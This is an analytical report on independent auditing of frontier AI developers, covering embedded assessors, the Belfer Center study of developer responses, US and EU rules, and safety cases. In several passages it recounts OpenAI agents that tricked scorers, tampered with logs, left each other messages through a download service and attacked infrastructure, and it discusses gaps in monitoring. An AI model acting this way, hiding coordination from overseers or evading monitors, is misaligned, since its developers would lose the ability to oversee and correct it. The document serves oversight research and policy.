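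In the first assessment of this type, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. By October, Anthropic had moved to a standing arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

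### Starting from the developer's claims

Assessors with a company's whole infrastructure in front of them still have to decide where to begin. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they begin with the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo wants to know whether models subvert their developers, and Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

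- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming found no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

These claims depend on one another. If the monitors could not have detected subversive reasoning, a clean record in internal use is weak evidence that no model attempted subversion. An assessor who has time to check only one claim should probably check the last, that the monitors could have detected such reasoning.

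*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six further claims about monitoring. The first, that monitors operate across all internal deployment contexts, is nearly the same as the sample claim. Separate claims are that monitors would detect a rogue deployment, meaning agents running inside the company without permission, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. An assessor who has confirmed only that monitors cover all internal deployment contexts should say so.

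OpenAI takes a similar approach in its guidance for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its risks, conditions, assumptions and limits stated. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases at every stage from training to public release, and to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception or cheating. It also wants them to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, which usually means partial knowledge of how a system works, and to test agents against its access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions.

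The most valuable item here is checking whether staff followed the conditions, because outsiders can't do that from a document. The guidance also gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and lets developers request redactions. Time for repairs is reasonable, because publishing a weakness in a monitor before it is fixed helps people exploit it. But without a firm deadline, a company could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

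The weakness of working from claims is that the developer largely decides what the auditor tests. Before July, OpenAI would hardly have thought to make a claim about whether agents could leave one another messages through a download service. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to investigate more widely for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's. A sensible compromise would reserve part of every assessment for questions that nobody listed in advance.

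### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example of access in practice is the investigation that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out into the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they wrote up their findings for the company, it invited them back for two days in early August to clarify how it had put the data together and to run more experiments. They noted in a second write-up that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for another two days with a fuller set.

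The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding that would have remained after a two-day investigation. Many of the agents' messages contained the term "PHASEONE", which the investigators took to be a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent directing much of the work.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs were also out of scope. These limits matter because much of what went wrong was how OpenAI staff responded to warnings. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but an outsider couldn't tell from their report whether the company would respond better next time.

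They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. If all three had read for ten hours on each of the six days, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An automated classifier separated attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs so poorly that they merged the two categories. These problems cast some doubt on their more detailed statistics, but much less on the main findings, which they could check against the messages.

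Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had done but couldn't rerun the model with, for example, a milder instruction to see whether it still attacked. Without direct access to the infrastructure data, they depended on OpenAI to assemble the evidence. They did not see a small fraction of the agents' activity.

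OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, but it had agreed from the start to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

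This was good access for outsiders with no legal right to it, and OpenAI deserves credit for widening it when the investigators complained. But it was still far less than an employee would have had, since an OpenAI engineer who needed the infrastructure data could have seen it without waiting to be invited.

### What "employee-like" has meant since

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. The four pilots OpenAI announced in November give evaluators much more access than the summer's investigators had, but less than Altman promised. Six people from Apollo will work at the company for four months, with access to selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), training data, monitoring systems and some researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site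 review of whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within that run.

The rules on talking to staff are the weakest part. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

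An auditor may be unable to publish what it learns from employees, even in approved conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that one research cluster has no monitor, Apollo can report the gap if it can find the cluster in the records. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unconfirmed claims, but it makes access to infrastructure data much more important, since Apollo would use that data to confirm what it hears.

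Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because it lets readers judge how far to trust everything else. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilots plausibly meet companies' pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but fall short of Altman's promise. The pilots look like steps towards the AAL-2 assurance level, each covering one part of what a full AAL-2 audit would examine.

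### Secrets, security and lawsuits

Developers have good reason to keep some information from competitors and attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise what the company can't share directly. The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

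Redaction can leave the public with very little of the evidence behind an audit. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is arguably also a safety reason. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

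Claims about monitoring should rarely need such heavy redaction. Knowing what share of agents a monitor covers wouldn't help a competitor much. A map of the unmonitored systems would help an attacker, but only until the company closed the gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, privacy, customer information, security and public safety.

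Giving more people deep access also increases the risk of leaks and theft. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access, because the company controls the equipment and the building. It can vet the assessors, supervise them, limit what they take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. But an engineer is unlikely to describe a manager's bad decision in front of a company minder, which is why the open letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations. Companies could reasonably supervise access to weights and training code while letting interviews take place unsupervised.

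Lawyers will worry that written findings could become evidence in court, especially after Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to publish findings and what to do if a court or government demands them. Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments and developers create limited legal protections for good-faith auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices and that the protections exempt no one from liability for real harm. Without the second condition, a company could invite an auditor mainly to avoid being sued over its problems.

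### Who audits, and who pays

METR did the pilot at Anthropic, led the investigation at OpenAI, has a team at Anthropic now, and is starting new work at OpenAI. It is hard to see how an organisation that size could do the same for every frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels, letting organisations combine their expertise on a single audit, and setting up a body to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. They also warn that if the profession grows too fast, audits could become a box-ticking exercise. (Several people at organisations that carry out assessments signed the open letter or co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the demand for more auditors comes partly from people who would do the work.)

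An auditor who depends on the company's money has a reason to be lenient. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Apollo Research asks for payment at a fair market rate that never depends on the outcome, and excludes from the work any staff with a financial interest in the company. Both policies are defensible. Refusing fees removes the most obvious pressure, but someone else has to pay the auditors, and donors may not want to fund routine checks on some of the world's richest companies.

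Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's pilots, studies the internal workings of models, and the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the pilot arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as independent confirmation than the work of the other three.

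An auditor can depend on a developer without being paid by it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they write that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but it also shows that even a careful, unpaid auditor feels pressure when the company can decide not to invite it back.

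The open letter calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Brundage and colleagues propose standardising contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year, but lets them choose which one.

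## Do outside findings change what developers do?

A developer can ignore an auditor's report even if the auditor has good access and independent funding. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to measure how often developers fail to act on outside findings. Their paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026.

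### The Belfer Center's count

The researchers sorted the findings in several steps:

| Group | Rule for inclusion | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | A distinct finding about frontier models in one of the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | A test result about an identifiable model or developer that may show a credible hazard, as developers' own safety frameworks define one | 211 |
| Significant risk | Meets risk criteria that the researchers fixed in advance | 179 |
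| No documented response | The company published no specific, proportionate fix that it credited to the finding | 154 |

Companies had documented a response to 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 14%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The definition of a hazard is fair to developers because it comes from their own frameworks. The standard for a response is much stricter. The company must have taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and must have publicly described that step and attributed it to the outside finding.

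Many real fixes would fail this test. Companies often fix security flaws quietly, and a company that announces a new filter may not mention who showed that the old one was weak. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often refer to outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their work. They also cite analyses suggesting that reporting has got worse. With so little reported, the Belfer researchers would have found few credited fixes even if developers had acted on most of what they were told.

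The study therefore can't establish how often developers act. The true response rate could be anywhere from 14%, if developers fixed none of the remaining 154 problems, to 100%, if they quietly fixed them all. It would pass one half if they made at least 65 uncredited fixes, which is quite possible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The Belfer researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify.

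The count could also be too generous, since a company can document a fix that doesn't work. And it includes only findings that reached the public. Charnock and colleagues describe exit clauses in assessment agreements, which let a developer cut the published result down to a statement that a review took place. An adverse finding suppressed in this way would never have entered the 1,120. (METR's Frontier Risk Report had better terms: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish without their approval.)

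Outside testing is also a fairly small part of what developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that 68% were internal. Outside evaluators, some of them partly funded by the developers, ran the other 166 or so.

Even a repair that works causes problems if the developer doesn't disclose it. Customers can't ask whether it held up, and other developers can't check their own models for the same flaw.

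### Fixes that developers credit to outsiders

Some outside tests have clearly led to changes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could control the systems it was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

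AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says that in response it made engineering fixes, retrained some classifiers and changed how it enforced its policies. This is roughly what the Belfer researchers were looking for: a problem that is described, along with who found it and the specific repair.

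In other cases, it is harder to tell whether outside findings led to the change. Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but by then the US government had forced the model off the market, so Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to act. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, it didn't cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since extended it to them. The test may have prompted that change, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, which had just embarrassed OpenAI.

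Companies could fix most of these problems without giving up much. No assessor's finding alone kept a model off the market in these cases, and developers don't seem to expect one to. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents them, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise. When a delay would be expensive, outside findings will probably affect a release only if someone other than the developer requires it.

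### What the rules require

Four sets of rules now deal with outside testing of frontier models, and they differ in who must test, who learns the result and whether anyone can act on it:

| Rules | Who must test | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Applies to companies that signed it; the Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026 |
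| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public, in summary; the state also gets incident reports | Nobody | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer; an independent auditor checks compliance every year | State officials; the public gets a redacted audit report | Nobody | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Nobody; agencies test models that developers volunteer | Federal agencies, which share results as they see fit | Nobody, under the order itself | In force, but the framework for applying it is unpublished |

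The EU's code comes closest to making outside tests compulsory. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), as well as testing the model itself. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The first exception gives the company a lot of discretion, because it makes the safety comparison itself.

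The company then reports to the AI Office, normally before the model goes on sale, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. But the AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign the code has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the four, only this one combines a duty to use outside testers with a public body that can order a model's withdrawal.

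California's law relies much more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules. A developer has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it may lawfully say it used none. The state can't check much with few verifiers, and the Carnegie report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents.

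### The Illinois audit

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, fills part of that gap. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance.

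According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety and to meet criteria for independence, including financial ones. The audit report must explain every departure from the law and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a redacted copy with a summary.

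This solves one problem the Belfer researchers had, because the public will know that an audit took place and whether the company passed. But the auditor mostly checks whether a company has followed its own framework. A developer that sets very high danger thresholds could comply and still release a model that other developers would hold back. The audit is also annual, so a report may describe a model that customers have stopped using.

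The law doesn't require a developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations either. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is trivial. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Their support may be sincere, but it also suggests they don't expect the audits to cost them much.

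The federal government could still challenge the law. President Trump has ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to contest state AI laws that are more than minimally burdensome. In mid-June, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign that the White House had yet sued a state over such a law.

These rules do little to help an institution that wants to use a model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes tailoring the results to what each reader needs. The developer and the body overseeing the auditors would get everything. A business whose use of the model was part of the evaluation would learn how the model performs in that setting, without the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. This seems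 much better than sending everyone the same redacted document, since a hospital and an emergency agency have different decisions to make.

### The federal order and its missing framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the US order of 2 June, deals only with cybersecurity. It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to help choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

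A classified test has advantages. Nobody can train a model to pass questions they have never seen, and the NSA knows things about attack methods that no private evaluator does. But outsiders can't check the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent would catch a mistake. It also objects that the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

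The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but some depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Those centres would be more independent of the companies than of the officials whose work they were checking, though their assessment would still be better than no check.

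The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and then declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the document and sued for it. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government handed over 132 pages in September, with nearly everything blacked out. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for outside testing because AISI, one of the most experienced evaluators, is part of another government.

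### The argument that it works as licensing

Critics across the political spectrum think the government already licenses frontier models in practice. Their evidence is mostly from June and July. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that cut off users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

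The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat such a request as optional. The centre, which is on the left and distrusts this president in particular, points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and that under secret rules the administration could give one political party's committee early access to a model and refuse the other's. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion about licensing in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted after release, without formal testing or agreed thresholds.

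On the other side, Just Security argues that the order creates no licence, that it could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the courts would immediately stop any attempt to enforce a permit system under it. This seems right about the order, but it is less reassuring about the government's conduct, because the government removed Fable 5 under existing export control law rather than the order. Courts can also help only a company that sues, and a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to wait twelve days.

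"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated two companies that summer. It is harder to judge whether it describes the framework, because the framework was finished only afterwards and almost nobody outside government has read it. The present arrangement is worse than an open licensing system in one respect, since a company that applies for an ordinary licence knows what the test is, gets a reason if it fails, and can appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with compulsory disclosure and court review. Amodei's legislative outline contains a similar power to block releases.

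The secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the government's tests change anything. The NSA may have found a serious weakness in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI repaired during those twelve days, which would mean the system worked well. It is also possible that the delay produced nothing and OpenAI's customers waited without getting any safer.

### The White House accord

The administration's other effort is public but no more binding. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it self-regulation. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire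 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (Stan lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, as the sixth company.)

By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company that hires an auditor by 31 December will have met that commitment even if the auditor takes two years to report.

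Still, this would bring outside auditors into Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX a year before Illinois requires them. The terms of the contracts will show how serious the companies are, especially whether they let the auditor publish without permission and require the company to respond.

### Whether staff can speak freely

Auditors learn a lot from employees, and a dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear what employees may tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

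The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. The two accounts may not conflict on the main facts, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing the work the company hired them for. OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, and a company that gives assessors access has to be able to discipline staff who share more than they should.

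Whoever is right, an engineer who knows about a gap in the monitoring and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving METR will probably say less to the next assessor unless the rules are very clear. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors came five weeks later and restrict conversations with staff who lack prior approval. The company could reduce employees' reluctance to talk by publishing a plain list of what any of them may tell an assessor without asking.

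The law only partly protects such employees. Illinois will forbid developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations of its act, and will require large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But a poorly designed monitor might not violate the act, so an engineer who described one to METR might have no protection.

### How nuclear inspectors work

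The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Nuclear power is a good comparison for embedded assessment because its inspectors also work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. The operator must give them an office and prompt access, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Operators pay for inspections through fees to the NRC but don't choose the inspectors. An inspector normally stays at a site for no more than seven years.

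The larger difference is what happens after an inspector finds a problem. The NRC grades each finding by its importance to safety, from green through white and yellow to red. The operator must correct even a green finding, and anything more serious leads to an extra inspection, which examines the cause and whether the operator has dealt with it. The NRC publishes most of its reports and can order a plant to shut down. Its rules also forbid operators to punish employees for bringing it a safety concern, even if the operator has broken no rule. An outsider repeating the Belfer study for nuclear plants could look up most of the answers.

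Even this system can fail when acting on a finding is expensive. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had missed the corrosion. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

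AI regulators can't copy the technical side of this yet, because nobody has comparable standards for a model that its developer may replace within months. The procedure is much easier to copy. Developers could reply publicly to every serious finding by a fixed date and let the people who found the problem test the fix. This wouldn't be much work, because the Belfer Center's 179 significant-risk findings, spread over three and a half years, come to about one a week for the whole industry.

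## A complete evaluation for one high-stakes use

A developer can respond properly to an outside finding only if everyone knows which of the developer's claims it undermines. In a safety case, the developer writes those claims down. The decision depends on the top claim, for example that a system is safe enough for a particular use over the next year. The developer also lists the supporting claims that would together establish the top claim, the evidence for each, and the assumptions that link the evidence to the claims. When a test fails, a reader can see which claims have lost their support and what the developer should stop doing.

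### Assumptions and kinds of argument

The assumptions behind a safety claim are usually its weakest part. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into a well-defended network because it failed a simulated attack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind this kind of claim: that the testers thought of every route to harm that matters, that a model that fails the simulated attack also can't carry out the real one, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

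They want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, outside experts to review them, and regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so enforcing the rule strictly would stop a lot of frontier work. A milder rule, which is easier to defend, would require a developer that can't justify an assumption to find an argument that doesn't need it.

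*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument to choose from:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system might be able to cause the harm, but the restrictions and monitoring around it would prevent that.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but would not, because it behaves as its developers intend.
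- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe.

Inability arguments stop working as models improve. OpenAI, for instance, can no longer make one about Astra's hacking skills and has to rely on arguments from control and trustworthiness. Deference arguments are meant for systems much more powerful than today's, and they are hard to make because someone must first establish by other means that the AI adviser is honest.

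### Reviews between stages

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds, and before large-scale internal use of some models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

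In the meantime, OpenAI has review gates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The company relies on different protections at each stage, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence before the next stage |
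|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet | Containment and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour |
| Staff use | The internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Further safety tests, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside tests of the most capable models |
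| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts | |

In Clymer and Gabrieli's terms, the research stage relies almost entirely on control, and each later stage relies more on trustworthiness. OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a large change in risk, because the model leaves the sandbox and can directly affect the company's own systems. But research can involve far more agents than an ordinary customer would run. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work together on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations.

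The gates have had some effect. OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI writes the standards and runs the reviews, so it decides how strict the gates are.

### City streets but not freeways

A review can approve a model for some uses and not others. Regulators of driverless cars, for example, approve them for particular kinds of road, and can withdraw approval for one kind without affecting the rest.

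On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The department modified Waymo's permit instead of cancelling it, so the cars kept running on city streets. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways.

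Waymo has a strong overall safety record. In September it reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 82% fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,026 that human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

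The ban is compatible with all of this. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, so they don't count as injury crashes, although a car driving among road workers could easily kill someone. An average can also hide poor performance on one type of road. If freeways accounted for 5% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, and Waymo's cars were no safer than people there, an 86% reduction everywhere else would still give an overall reduction of 82%. The institute's results also varied widely between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

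Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May to fix how its cars respond to construction zones. It filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incursions, and later resumed service. The November incidents happened after that repair, so a regulator should want evidence that the next repair works, as well as a description of it. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which is a sensible way to gather that evidence.

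An AI agent has no roads to confine it, so its operator has to use permissions, credentials and network barriers to limit where it can act. These controls are easier to change by accident than a road is.

### An agent for an electricity operator

A regional company that distributes electricity to 600,000 homes wants an AI agent to find and repair flaws in its software. (The company, its agent and all the figures in this example are invented.) The company has good reason to want one now, during what OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes as a brief "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last, since the same abilities help attackers.

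The operator begins with a top claim that could turn out to be false: over the next year, using the agent will add less than a 1-in-500 chance of a power cut affecting more than 10,000 homes. It then proposes a deployment boundary:

| Subject | Proposed boundary |
|---|---|
| Users | Twelve named security engineers |
| Software | Business software, such as billing and the customer website, and control software, which opens and closes switches in substations |
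| Permissions | Read source code, run programs in isolated copies, and propose repairs; no access to live systems |
| Network | One private connection to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and a read-only store of software packages |
| Data | No customer records and no passwords for live systems |
| Oversight | Two engineers approve each repair, and a separate team installs it |

The store is read-only because OpenAI's agents turned a similar service into a message board and a way out to the internet.

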